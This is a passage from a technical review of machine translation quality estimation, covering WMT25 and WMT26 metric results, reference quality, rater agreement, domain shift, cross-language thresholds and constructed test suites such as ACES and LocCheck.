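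At the segment level, the highest-ranked metrics were chrF and YiSi-1, which uses word vectors to compare a translation's meaning with the reference's. This was unexpected, and Lavie and colleagues have no firm explanation, though they mention the hard texts, the long segments, the smaller number of segments and the wider range of languages. The new SPA measure does not explain why these metrics did well at the system level, because ordinary pairwise accuracy gave almost the same results.

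Lavie and colleagues also suspected that the way some translation systems were trained affected the results. Some developers train their systems to score well on a metric such as COMET, and the metric then rates those systems higher than people do. The organisers repeated the system-level analysis with only the systems that probably lacked this training, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. COMETKiwi rose from 0.526 to 0.551 and the reference-free MetricX-25 from 0.681 to 0.747, while GPT-4.1 stayed at the top with 0.840. But the translation-only sentinel gained more than any of them, from 0.572 to 0.684, so COMETKiwi fell further behind it. Operators should still avoid checking a translation system with the metric that its developers trained it on.

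On English–Italian and English–Maasai, the two pairs without references, GEMBA-V2 scored best overall, with 0.764 at the system level and 0.512 at the segment level. COMETKiwi again scored below the translation-only sentinel on both measures. These scores are averages over two very different languages, so they are not very reliable.

The predictors rank differently when the task is to detect very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues looked at translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong variety or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, or Serbian in Latin letters. For each predictor they chose, in hindsight, the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table shows the F1 for three languages.

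| Rater or predictor | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| GEMBA-V2 | 76% | 25% | 29% |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

COMETKiwi beat GEMBA-V2 at this task in all three languages, although GEMBA-V2 was much better at ranking. The 76% F1 for Arabic probably comes from flagging every translation, which would give that score if about 60% of them were disasters. In all three languages, the best predictors scored well below a second human rater.

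Other researchers have since confirmed that segment-level scores are weak. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, tested three reference-free predictors on 25,824 human-rated translations from WMT25. MetricX-24 picked the better of two translations 58.3% of the time, COMETKiwi-XL 56.6% and xCOMET-XL 55.9%, where chance would give 50%. Among the best-rated translations of each of 1,409 paragraphs, which averaged 94 out of 100, the correlation between scores and human ratings was 0.495 for MetricX-24, 0.166 for xCOMET-XL and 0.071 for COMETKiwi-XL. COMETKiwi-XL scores therefore gave almost no information about differences in quality among very good translations.

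The results are more encouraging for choosing between two translation systems. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. The required gap is 0.048 for COMETKiwi, 2.1 points for GEMBA-V2 and 2.4 for the reference-free MetricX-25. They warn against using these figures as a substitute for human evaluation.

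### Do references still help?

The WMT25 organisers state in their paper's title that references still help. The cleanest comparison is MetricX-25, which reached 0.539 at the segment level with references and 0.524 without them, a small but real gap. TASER's gap is larger, 0.549 against 0.499, but references may not explain most of it. The TASER team also ran its reference version on English–Italian and English–Maasai, which had no references, and it still beat the reference-free version by 0.528 to 0.493. The prompt or some other difference between the versions probably matters more.

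The strong results of chrF and YiSi-1 also depended on good references. WMT has people rate the reference translations along with the machine output. The reference was clearly the best translation in five language pairs but ranked in the middle in three others. The system-level results of chrF, YiSi-1 and BLEU were about 0.15 lower on average in the three pairs with weak references. Several reference-free LLM judges did better in those pairs.

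Weak references have become common. In the language pairs examined in *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the human reference ranked first in five of six in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. Part of this variation arises because some groups of annotators mark far more errors than others. The rankings don't have this problem because the same people rated the reference and the machine output.

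The paper's main experiment tests how errors in a reference affect metric scores. Kim and colleagues took post-edited references for English into German, Chinese and Korean and damaged them in seven ways, for example by adding typos, reversing a negation or replacing a name. A sensible metric should score the same translation higher against the clean reference than against the damaged one. Most metrics did so for most kinds of damage, but replaced names were the exception. xCOMET gave the higher score against the damaged reference in 27% of segments and MetricX-24 in 23%. These rates rose to 38% and 30% when few names had changed, which is the more realistic condition because real references with a wrong name usually contain only one.

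The paper's most striking result is that replacing names in the references raised chrF scores in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average. This is harder to believe, because changing a name should make a reference less similar to a translation. GPT-5.5 produced these damaged references and may have changed other wording too. Another test used real errors in German references. chrF and xCOMET gave sound translations lower scores when the reference was flawed, but so did COMETKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, so some of the drop must come from the segments being harder.

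A third option is to make references by machine. WMT's 2026 contest had ten language pairs with no human references, and Kanojia and colleagues built "pseudo-references" for them and for six other pairs. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, MetricX-24 scored them, and a program picked one, with some help from other checks. GPT-5.5 repaired a few of the weakest.

The human ratings from WMT26 provided a test of the result. Thirty translation systems were ranked by chrF, once against the pseudo-references and once against human translations, using 1,363 segments that had both. Kendall's τ with the raters' ranking was 0.83 for the pseudo-references and 0.82 for the human translations, so the pseudo-references were as good as human ones for ranking systems, at least with chrF. However, they were biased toward GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them. It got the highest chrF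 score of any system, while the raters placed it eighth.

The raters also scored the pseudo-references, so their scores test MetricX-24's choices. Where MetricX-24 had selected a translation from a frontier model, the result was within two points (out of 100) of the strongest systems in the contest. Where it had selected one from a smaller open model specialised in translation, the result was 14 to 17 points lower, so the raters clearly disagreed with those selections.

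Reference-free judges may be biased against human translators. In the WMT26 data, the FACET judge ranked post-edited human translations first or second in all six language pairs that had them, while translations that people had written from scratch came 13th on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may reward polished text or penalise translators who depart from the structure of the source, but they could not test either explanation.

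### Marking the errors

Predictors in the WMT25 contest also had to mark error spans, and their agreement with human raters was poor. WMT calculated an F1 score from the characters that both a predictor and a human rater had marked, with half credit if they disagreed about severity. GemSpanEval had the highest average, 13.5%. The two versions of xCOMET got 12.1% and 12.6%, and the main entry from Phrase got 9.1%. A second human rater, compared with the first in the same way, got 47.5%.

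The average overstates how consistent human raters are. For Maasai, where raters often marked an entire segment as wrong, the second rater reached 93%, but for Japanese and Chinese only 12%. A predictor from a team called AIP reached 10% for Japanese, which is nearly as good as a person but too low to show a post-editor where to look.

The ranking of the predictors also depends on how the organisers calculate agreement. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) criticises the WMT25 measure because it gives long spans more weight than short ones. Suppose a translation for a patient has two errors, an invented clause of 45 characters and the word "fifty" in place of "fifteen". A predictor that marks only the clause finds 45 of the 50 wrong characters, a recall of 90%. One that marks only "fifty" has a recall of 10%, though it found the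 error that could harm the patient. The paper proposes calculating the overlap for each error separately and then averaging, which gives both predictors 50%.

They also show that predictors' rankings can depend heavily on how F1 is averaged. One method pools the errors from all translations and calculates a single F1, while the other calculates an F1 for each translation and averages the results. In the MQM test sets they examined, between 19% and 77% of translations had no marked errors. With the second method, a predictor gets full marks on such a translation if it lists no errors and zero if it lists any, so it can do well by marking very little. Under WMT's own overlap rule, one of Phrase's entries ranked 11th of 13 with the first method and 1st with the second. Qwen3 235B, an open LLM that the researchers had only prompted, went from 1st to 12th.

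Perrella and colleagues recommend using the first method with their own overlap rule. With both, Qwen3 235B ranked first and the reference-free version of GemSpanEval ranked second, two places ahead of the version that used references. So references did not clearly help with finding errors, though this ranking covers only Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean.

### How far human raters agree

Contest results are hard to interpret without knowing how well two people would agree on the same task. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured this on WMT23 data in which three sets of annotators marked the same English–German and Chinese–English translations under MQM. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Unlike a rank correlation, it also drops if one rater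 is stricter than another. Researchers usually want an α of at least 0.667 before drawing tentative conclusions, and agreement on the MQM scores was well below that.

The spans matched better than the WMT25 results would suggest because the researchers also used a more lenient rule that counts any overlap as a match. The table shows the F1 between two human annotators and between a human and the best of four LLMs.

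| What the annotators had to agree on | Two people | A person and the best LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.15 |

LLMs came close to people on major errors and were much worse on minor ones. That will matter more as translation improves, because the remaining errors will mostly be minor.

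The last row matters most to anyone who wants to publish translations without review. Two professional annotators hardly ever agreed on which segments were free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the segments. In a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs, one annotator will usually mark something small, and another will mark something else or nothing.

Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue rather than taste. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review existing error marks made by themselves, a colleague or a machine. This improved the annotations, mainly by catching errors missed the first time. In a shared evaluation, a predictor loses points for finding a real error that the rater missed, so flawed ratings make predictors look somewhat weaker than they are.

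### The yes/no contest of 2026

WMT (2026) changed both the ratings and the references. The references are now post-edited or machine-generated instead of written from scratch by translators. The 21 language pairs include some with Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, which have very little training data. The organisers dropped English–Korean because they could not get people to rate it.

The task of detecting error-free segments (a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors) is closer to an operator's decision than either of the 2025 measures. WMT does not allow references and ranks entries by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). One baseline labels every segment faulty and gets an MCC of 0.

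WMT also turns entries from the score and span contests into yes/no labels unless a team opts out, so the results should cover many existing predictors as well as those built for the task. Two conditions make the task harder. Each text comes with instructions for the translator, and failing to follow them counts as an error. The raters can also see the video or screenshot the text came from, so they may catch mistakes that a predictor working from text alone can't.

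Garland and Berger, like Kim and colleagues, described their entries before the official results came out, so neither paper reports a score. The low agreement between human annotators at WMT23 gives some reason to expect low scores. If two annotators reach an F1 of only 0.10 on which segments are clean, no predictor can match both of them well.

*Contrastive ESA* (2026) introduces a rating method that may help raters agree. Almaghout and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which annotators agreed more when they marked two translations side by side. But that experiment used MQM and pairs of translations. The WMT26 label also depends on a fixed cut-off of 85, so two raters who give a translation 84 and 86 produce opposite labels even though they have almost the same opinion of it.

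## How predictors do on unfamiliar domains and languages

Most trained predictors learned from the ratings of earlier WMT contests, which often use the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year. An operator may instead have chemical safety sheets, menu labels or chat messages. Researchers call this difference between the training text and the text in use a domain shift.

### Biomedical abstracts

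After the 2022 metrics contest, the WMT organisers wrote that fine-tuned neural metrics were "also robust to different domains". Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested this on abstracts of biomedical papers. They took translations in 11 language directions that 21 teams had submitted to a WMT biomedical contest. Forty-six linguists with experience of medical texts marked the errors under MQM, producing about 25,000 rated segments.

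Correlations from the two test sets are hard to compare directly, partly because 72% of the biomedical segments had no marked error, against 45% of the WMT segments. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over a simple baseline, the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. These three only compare the translation's wording with a reference, so they have no training domain. (TER counts the edits that would turn the translation into the reference.) The table shows each metric's Kendall's τ with the human ratings and its lead over this baseline.

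| Metric | τ, WMT text | τ, biomedical text | Lead, WMT text | Lead, biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| COMET, with references | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET-QE, without references | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| GEMBA, without references | 0.222 | 0.173 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| BERTScore, with references | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
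| Prism-src, without references | 0.121 | 0.267 | –0.021 | 0.099 |

COMET and COMET-QE, a forerunner of COMETKiwi, were trained on WMT ratings and lost more than half of their lead. BERTScore and Prism-src were not trained on human ratings. BERTScore compares word vectors from a language model, and its lead shrank only a little. Prism-src scores a translation by the probability that a multilingual translation model gives it. It was the worst of the three reference-free metrics in the table on WMT text and the best on biomedical text. GEMBA also lost its lead, but the reason is unclear because it only prompts an OpenAI model whose training data is not public.

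In further experiments, Zouhar and colleagues traced the problem to the ratings COMET was trained on. They trained it for different lengths of time on WMT data, and it was weak on biomedical text at every stage, so it had not lost an ability it once had. Training the underlying language model on more biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's τ on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

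The size of each lead depends on which simple metrics go into the baseline average, so the baseline is less neutral than the method assumes. Between WMT and biomedical text, BLEU's τ rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The study also covers only one unfamiliar domain, and "biomedical" is a loose label. *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) points out that medical data can range from clinical reports to public health texts, and therefore defines a domain by where the texts came from, not by topic. On that definition, a result for journal abstracts is weak evidence about performance on discharge letters.

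### Correlated errors

In the biomedical study, the two sets of text also had different raters and translation systems, and either could affect the result. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) held both constant. For each of three language pairs, the same people rated the output of the same six translation systems on news, which is familiar to the metrics, and on two unfamiliar technical domains. They produced 18,800 annotations under ESA, with several people rating the same translations.

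At first the metrics seemed surprisingly robust to the change of domain, and their agreement with human ratings of single segments reached 0.69. But this agreement can be misleading if people rate some kinds of text more consistently than others. Suppose a metric's agreement with a rater is 0.60 on both news and chemistry, while two raters agree with each other at 0.62 on news and 0.80 on chemistry. The metric is nearly as good as a second rater on news but much worse than one on chemistry.

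Most of the metrics' apparent robustness disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for differences between raters. On the chemical texts, agreement was 0.78 to 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 for human raters. The researchers recommend always comparing a metric's agreement with that between human raters in the same domain.

Averaging the ratings of several people raised human agreement by up to 0.11. It works because, as Hämmerl and colleagues summarise the finding, the raters' errors are independent noise around a "true" rating. The errors of metrics tend to be correlated. If n raters or metrics have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have the correlation ρ, then:

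variance of the average's error = σ² × [ρ + (1 – ρ)/n]

If each rater or metric has a typical error of 12 points on a 100-point scale, averaging four raters with independent errors (ρ = 0) halves it to 6 points. Averaging four metrics whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.5 reduces it only to about 9.5, and averaging a thousand such metrics would still leave about 8.5, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

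Predictors fine-tuned on the same WMT ratings are likely to have the same gaps. If a technical term was missing from those ratings, several of them may give its correct translation a low score. An operator who publishes a safety sheet because three of these predictors gave it high scores has made fewer than three independent checks. Scoring more text with one predictor doesn't correct such errors either. If it always scores the right term too low, a larger sample makes the average score more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

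### Software and product text

LocQE is the most detailed study of a commercial domain. Hämmerl and colleagues used data from the translation company LILT, including technical documentation, interface text and lists of product features. Reviewers had post-edited many of these texts, and each edit can test whether a predictor scores the reviewer's version above the machine translation. Random guessing would be right half the time.

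COMETKiwi passed 53.1% of LILT's tests, compared with 66.2% of similar tests built from WMT24 ratings. Across the ten languages reported separately, its pass rate on LILT's tests ranged from 48.6% for French to 55.0% for Swedish. GEMBA, used here as a prompt for GPT-4.1, passed 63.8% of the WMT24 tests and did worse than COMETKiwi on LILT's.

Part of this weakness comes from the test itself, since some edits are a matter of taste. In a check on 317 English–German segments, German-speaking language technologists preferred the final human version 61% of the time and the machine translation 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. If a tie counts as half a pass, people would pass about 74% of the tests, which is a fairer target than 100%. COMETKiwi still scored much closer to guessing.

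Hämmerl and colleagues also made LocHD, a data set with human scores. Commercial systems translated 300 English segments from a client project, mostly interface text and help pages, into ten languages, and professional translators rated the results with ESA. COMETKiwi's τ with these ratings was only 0.107, and GEMBA's was much higher. GEMBA was therefore better at scoring translations of different texts on one scale, which a release threshold requires, but worse at choosing between two versions of the same text. Only one person rated each translation, so these results can't be compared with agreement between human raters.

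A third set, LocCheck, tests details that translators consider obvious mistakes. The two translations in each pair are identical except for one detail, such as a digit or a space. COMETKiwi gave the correct version the higher score in 45.1% of the pairs from LILT's data and 30.1% of those from public data. Three of its scores, on a 100-point scale, show the kinds of failure:

- French typography puts a non-breaking space, which prevents a line break, before an exclamation mark. A sentence about cargo trousers got 84.83 with the space and 84.83 without it.
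- A German sentence with a long number got 85.91 when the number was right and 85.57 when it was wrong.
- An English exercise contained a blank for the learner to fill in. The German version that kept the blank got 78.89, and one that filled it with an invented verb got 84.20.

The first failure comes from the tokeniser, the program that splits a text into pieces for the network. COMETKiwi's tokeniser removes spaces at the end of a segment and turns special spaces into ordinary ones, so the score can't depend on them. The second failure is harder to notice in test results, because COMETKiwi scored the translation with the correct number higher in 85.2% of such pairs. But the two scores in the example differ by only a third of a point, and with a release threshold of 85, the translation with the wrong number would still reach the reader.

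### Retraining on post-edits

Hämmerl and colleagues then adapted COMETKiwi to LILT's texts without new ratings. They changed the tokeniser to keep spaces and turned the post-edits into two kinds of training data.

- **Artificial scores.** They measured how similar each machine translation was to its edited version with a variant of chrF. If the reviewer had corrected a number, a web address or a name marked "do not translate", they subtracted 20 points, because such errors are serious but change few characters. The predictor learned to reproduce these scores.
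- **Preference pairs.** The predictor learned to score the edited version above the original by a margin of at least 0.02.

The loss for a preference pair is:

loss = max(0, 0.02 – (score of the edited version – score of the original))

The loss is zero when the edited version scores at least 0.02 higher than the original. If the edited version gets 0.80 and the original 0.79, the loss is 0.01. If the scores are reversed, it is 0.03. The next table compares the original COMETKiwi with versions that learned from 15,000 examples and had the new tokeniser. Hämmerl and colleagues checked general ability with ACES, a large public set of constructed translation errors, on which higher scores are better.

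| Training data | Passed on LILT's edits | τ on LocHD | Passed on WMT24 | ACES score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original COMETKiwi) | 53.1% | 0.107 | 66.2% | 17.9 |
| Artificial scores only | 51.1% | 0.145 | 65.5% | 14.6 |
| Preference pairs only | 66.9% | 0.044 | 63.9% | 3.7 |
| Both, in a ratio of 2 to 1 | 59.6% | 0.135 | 67.6% | 12.0 |

Training on pairs alone gave by far the best results on LILT's edits but ruined the predictor for other purposes. The loss does not measure a translation's absolute quality, so training squeezed all the scores into a band about 0.04 wide. That is enough to order two versions of a sentence, but it leaves very little room to separate a good translation of one sentence from a bad translation of another. Mixing in the artificial scores kept the range wide and improved everything in the table except the ACES score, which fell by a third.

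The gains should carry over to new customers of the same company, because no client's project appeared in both the training and the test data. They also carry over between languages to some extent. A version trained on public English–German texts from ASICS, Emerson and DigitalOcean, with some WMT data added, raised the average on LILT's edits in the ten languages from 51.7% to 55.6%. Arabic gained about 8 points and Japanese about 11, but Turkish lost almost 5. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

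Retraining on post-edits fixed only some of the details in LocCheck, so Hämmerl and colleagues added 5,000 constructed pairs that followed the same rules as the test. The table shows how often the correct version scored higher in pairs from LILT's data.

| Detail | Original COMETKiwi | Retrained on post-edits | With constructed pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long numbers | 85.2% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
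| Web addresses | 78.8% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| Spaces at the start or end | 25.5% | 39.3% | 78.2% |
| French non-breaking spaces | 42.0% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Text in capitals | 22.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Unwanted full stop | 40.2% | 49.4% | 92.6% |
| Spanish ¿ and ¡ | 96.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| All checks | 45.1% | 64.1% | 89.6% |

On the public pairs, the retrained version reached only 46.3%, still below guessing, and the constructed examples raised this to 86.1%. A predictor can learn almost any such rule if somebody writes it down and generates examples, but this doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought of. The added examples also lowered average accuracy on LILT's edits in the ten languages to 54.1%, after retraining had raised it from 51.7% to 57.5%. Hämmerl and colleagues think the reviewers may not apply these rules consistently. They suggest keeping simple rule-based checks alongside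 the predictor, which makes sense for numbers, since a short program can compare the digits in the source and the translation exactly.

LocQE needs post-edits, which a company may not have for a new domain. Hämmerl and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Sharami and others that needs only existing translations. A translation system translates the source texts again, and the TER between its output and the existing translation becomes the training score. The predictor first learns from general data and then from data closer and closer to the target domain. However, an independent translation may differ from the machine's in many harmless ways, and TER counts them all as edits.

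In a dissertation, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami argues that quality estimation suffers more from domain shift than translation does, because it depends on scarce human annotations. The dissertation concludes that predictors, like translation systems, benefit significantly from training on the target domain. Another option is to start with much broader training data. Tom Kocmi and others trained MS-COMET, published in 2022, on up to 3.5 million rated segments covering 15 domains and more than 110 languages.

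### Informal text

Chat messages and social media posts are another unfamiliar domain. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had LLMs translate English sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without an instruction about the audience and tone. The French translation of "I am glad that you agree", a sarcastic message between friends, used the formal *vous* without the instruction, but when given the instruction, the model used *tu* and conveyed the lighter tone.

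Merx and colleagues used xCOMET and an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score translations that a 27-billion-parameter model produced with and without an instruction. The judge scored the translation with the instruction higher while xCOMET scored it lower in 21% to 50% of segments from conversations and social media, depending on the language and the type of text, but in only about 10% of segments from how-to guides and general web pages.

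One native speaker per language rated 160 translations. The judge's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73 to 0.87, and xCOMET's at 0.27 to 0.62. However, the judge's prompt contained the instruction and xCOMET's input did not. Merx and colleagues ran xCOMET with references, some of which were rather formal, and this may explain part of the disagreement. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about predictors that work without references.

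*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) tests reference-free predictors on Russian memes translated into English. The scores of three neural predictors had near-zero or negative correlations with the human evaluation. On the meme passages, the predictors tended to give high scores to translations that a model had produced unaided and low scores to those it had produced with an analysis of the meme, while the human evaluation ranked them the other way round. The predictors gave higher scores to wording close to the source, which is often wrong for a joke. Memes are an extreme case, but a customer's idiom or sarcastic complaint could cause the same problem.

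### Languages with few or no ratings

Human ratings cover far fewer languages than translation systems do. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents models from Meta that translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with at least some success. Reference translations can't fill the gap, since even the team's own test collection, the largest of its kind, covers only 275 languages. The team therefore built BLASER 3, a reference-free predictor that accepts source texts in more than 1,600 languages. Its encoder represents sentences from all these languages in a shared space, so ratings in some languages can help with others.

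Met-BOUQuET, a set of human ratings in 161 translation directions, was collected to test BLASER 3. BLASER 3's correlation with these ratings was several points higher than that of earlier metrics. But even if every direction had a different source language, the set would cover only a tenth of the languages that BLASER 3 accepts, so its accuracy on the rest has to be extrapolated.

The figure of 1,600 also refers only to the source side. Translating into a small language is harder, because many models can understand such languages but fail to write them. Alastruey and colleagues warn that the output can look fluent but be unintelligible or unrelated to the target language.

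In experiments by Merx and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters failed on 45.5% of Javanese segments when it had instructions to follow, mostly by answering in the wrong language, such as Indonesian, or by not translating at all. COMETKiwi's input does not specify the target language, so a good Indonesian sentence might score well even when the customer wanted Javanese. Language identification software could catch many of these cases before quality estimation.

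### One threshold for many languages

A company that translates into 20 languages would like to set one score threshold for all of them. This works only if a given score means the same quality in every language, which is difficult to check because translation quality usually differs between languages too.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, avoided the problem by making translations of known quality. They started with 102 English sentences that professionals had translated into nine languages: Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o inserted four types of major error (additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated phrases), and native speakers removed the unsuitable errors. The researchers then combined the remaining errors to make versions with zero to five errors each. A Lao version and a German version with two errors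 each therefore have the same MQM score, –10.

Across languages, the metrics gave different scores to translations of equal quality, and the scores fell at different rates as errors were added. Because the rates differ, a simple correction fails, as the invented scores below show.

| | German | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| One major error | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.80 for both languages, people have to check every Sinhala translation, including the perfect ones. A threshold of 0.75 releases the perfect Sinhala translation, but also the German one with a major error. If the operator adds 0.09 to every Sinhala score so that the perfect translations match, the faulty Sinhala translation gets 0.83 and passes the threshold of 0.80. To make the faulty translations match as well, the operator also has to stretch the Sinhala scores so that one error lowers the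 score by 0.08, as it does in German.

Differences of this size would matter a great deal because reference-free scores vary so little. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the average scores of nine translation systems. Human averages ranged from 78.6 to 90.9 out of 100, about 12% of the scale, but the reference-free predictors' averages covered only 3% to 6%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst systems would be 0.03 to 0.06 apart, less than the hypothetical gap of 0.09 between perfect German and perfect Sinhala translations. A single threshold could then sort translations mostly by language.

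Liu and colleagues propose rescaling each language's scores using the metric's score distribution for that language in *XQ-MEval*. In their tests, this reduced the differences in score range between languages and made averages over several languages fairer. The method depends on the translations used for rescaling being equally good in every language. If an operator rescaled with the scores of ordinary output, and the Sinhala translations were worse, the rescaling would hide the difference and lead the operator to release more bad Sinhala translations.

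The test data is also artificial. The four error types make up 46.3% of the errors in existing MQM data, and real translations have other faults, such as bad grammar. Rescaling can't fix a predictor that ranks translations badly within a language. On the constructed data, the 2022 COMETKiwi had a τ of 0.90 with the known quality of simulated systems, but 0.44 for single translations. The reference-free MetricX had 0.83 and 0.32. Calibration on a checked sample from each language is still the safest basis for a threshold, but such samples are hardest to get in the languages where predictors have had the least training.

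## What constructed test cases show about the scores

Human ratings show how often a predictor is wrong but seldom why, because a bad translation usually differs from a good one in several ways. Researchers therefore build test cases by changing one thing in a translation, such as a digit or the gender of a noun, or by keeping the translation and removing or replacing part of the input. A wrong digit should lower the score, and an equally correct alternative should leave it unchanged. LocCheck, from the previous section, used this method.

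Constructed test cases can show that a predictor misses a specific kind of error, but not how much this matters in use, which also depends on how common the error is. If a predictor misses half of all wrong numbers and 1 translation in 1,000 has one, it misses a wrong number in 1 of every 2,000 translations. If a weak translation system gets a number wrong in 1 translation out of 20, the same predictor misses a wrong number in 1 of every 40. The people who build the cases choose the errors, so a good result is no evidence about errors they did not think of.

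### Removing half the input

In 2020, Shuo Sun, Francisco Guzmán and Lucia Specia found that quality estimation models could perform well using only the source or only the translation. Either text alone gives some indication of quality, because long, complicated sources tend to be translated badly and clumsy translations are often inaccurate too. The good results were therefore weak evidence that the models compared the two texts.

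WMT's 2025 contest included sentinel metrics that use only the source or only the translation, to test how well a metric can score with each shortcut. The source-only sentinel failed at the segment level, but the translation-only one scored slightly above COMETKiwi, which uses both.

### ACES

ACES is the broadest collection of constructed errors, with 68 kinds of accuracy error in 146 language pairs. A metric passes an item if it scores a correct translation above an incorrect one. In some items the reference is deliberately ambiguous, and only the source shows which translation is right.

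Nikita Moghe and others ran 47 metrics on ACES and published the results in 2025. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) summarise the main finding in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*: metrics that use references often fail to use the source and give a higher score to the translation whose wording is closer to the reference. LLM judges were unreliable across error types. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) point out in *MSLC25* that reference-free metrics had particular trouble with text in the wrong language.

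### Replacing the source or the reference

Gain and colleagues used ACES to support an argument about what evaluation should measure. They argue that a translation is accurate if it preserves the meaning of its source, and that a reference is only one translator's version of that meaning. They call a metric "source-free" if it compares a translation with a reference without using the source.

In the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", "his" could refer to either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a metric that relies on the reference may penalise a translation that keeps the ambiguity, although the source supports it. Such a metric can also miss a mistake that the translation shares with the reference. The paper that gives this example concludes that quality estimation should be a primary method for judging accuracy, not a fallback for when references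 are missing.

One experiment tested three metrics that take a source, a translation and a reference. The metrics scored 6,902 correct ACES translations in 14 directions, first with an unrelated source and the right reference, then with the right source and an unrelated reference. A metric that relied mainly on the source would give worse scores with the wrong source than with the wrong reference. The table shows the average scores. For MetricX-24, lower is better.

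| Metric | Everything matches | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Items where the wrong reference did more damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 99.5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24 | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 74.9% |

COMET's scores hardly depended on the source. With a release threshold of 0.80, the average translation would still pass after its source sentence was replaced with a completely different one. xCOMET and MetricX scores depended strongly on both the source and the reference. For translations into English, MetricX depended much more on the reference than on the source, but for translations out of English it depended about equally on both. MetricX may rely more on whichever text is in English, but every direction in the test included English, so the experiment can't show whether it does.

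Replacing a reference with an unrelated one is an extreme test, since real references are almost never about something else. For a metric trained on matching references, a mismatch is reasonable evidence of a bad translation. When Kim and colleagues damaged references more mildly, most metrics gave sensible scores for most kinds of damage, though not for replaced names.

Some evidence also suggests that references are more useful than the source. In 2024 experiments by Huang and others, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked translation systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given the reference and the translation, and 0.876 when also given the source. Gain and colleagues, who discuss these experiments, argue that LLMs are better at comparing two texts in the same language than in different languages, and that leaving out the source would only hide this weakness.

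This reply is fair about accuracy, but it doesn't make reference-free scores any better. Without a reference, a predictor has to compare texts across languages, which is harder than comparing texts in the same language. Huang and others also found that even strong LLMs can overlook the source when looking for obvious errors.

The dispute about references began before neural metrics. In 2016, Marina Fomicheva and Lucia Specia reported that a reference can influence the people who rate translations against it. A year later, Ma and others found no significant evidence of this under their own conditions.

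### Tests built to break the predictors

WMT also invites outside teams to build test sets that expose weaknesses in metrics. Each team submits its set, metric developers score it, and the team analyses the scores. Lavie and colleagues describe the four sets from 2025.

| Test set | What it contains | Language pairs | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | Translations that drift into fluent but irrelevant text | 3 | 3,326 |
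| GAMBIT+ | Masculine and feminine versions of the same translation | 33 | 289,443 |
| MSLC25 | Very poor output, empty strings and other unusual cases | 2 | 369 |
| SSA-MTE | Human-rated translations involving African languages | 11 | 12,769 |

WMT repeated the invitation in 2026, when teams could also target the detection of error-free segments.

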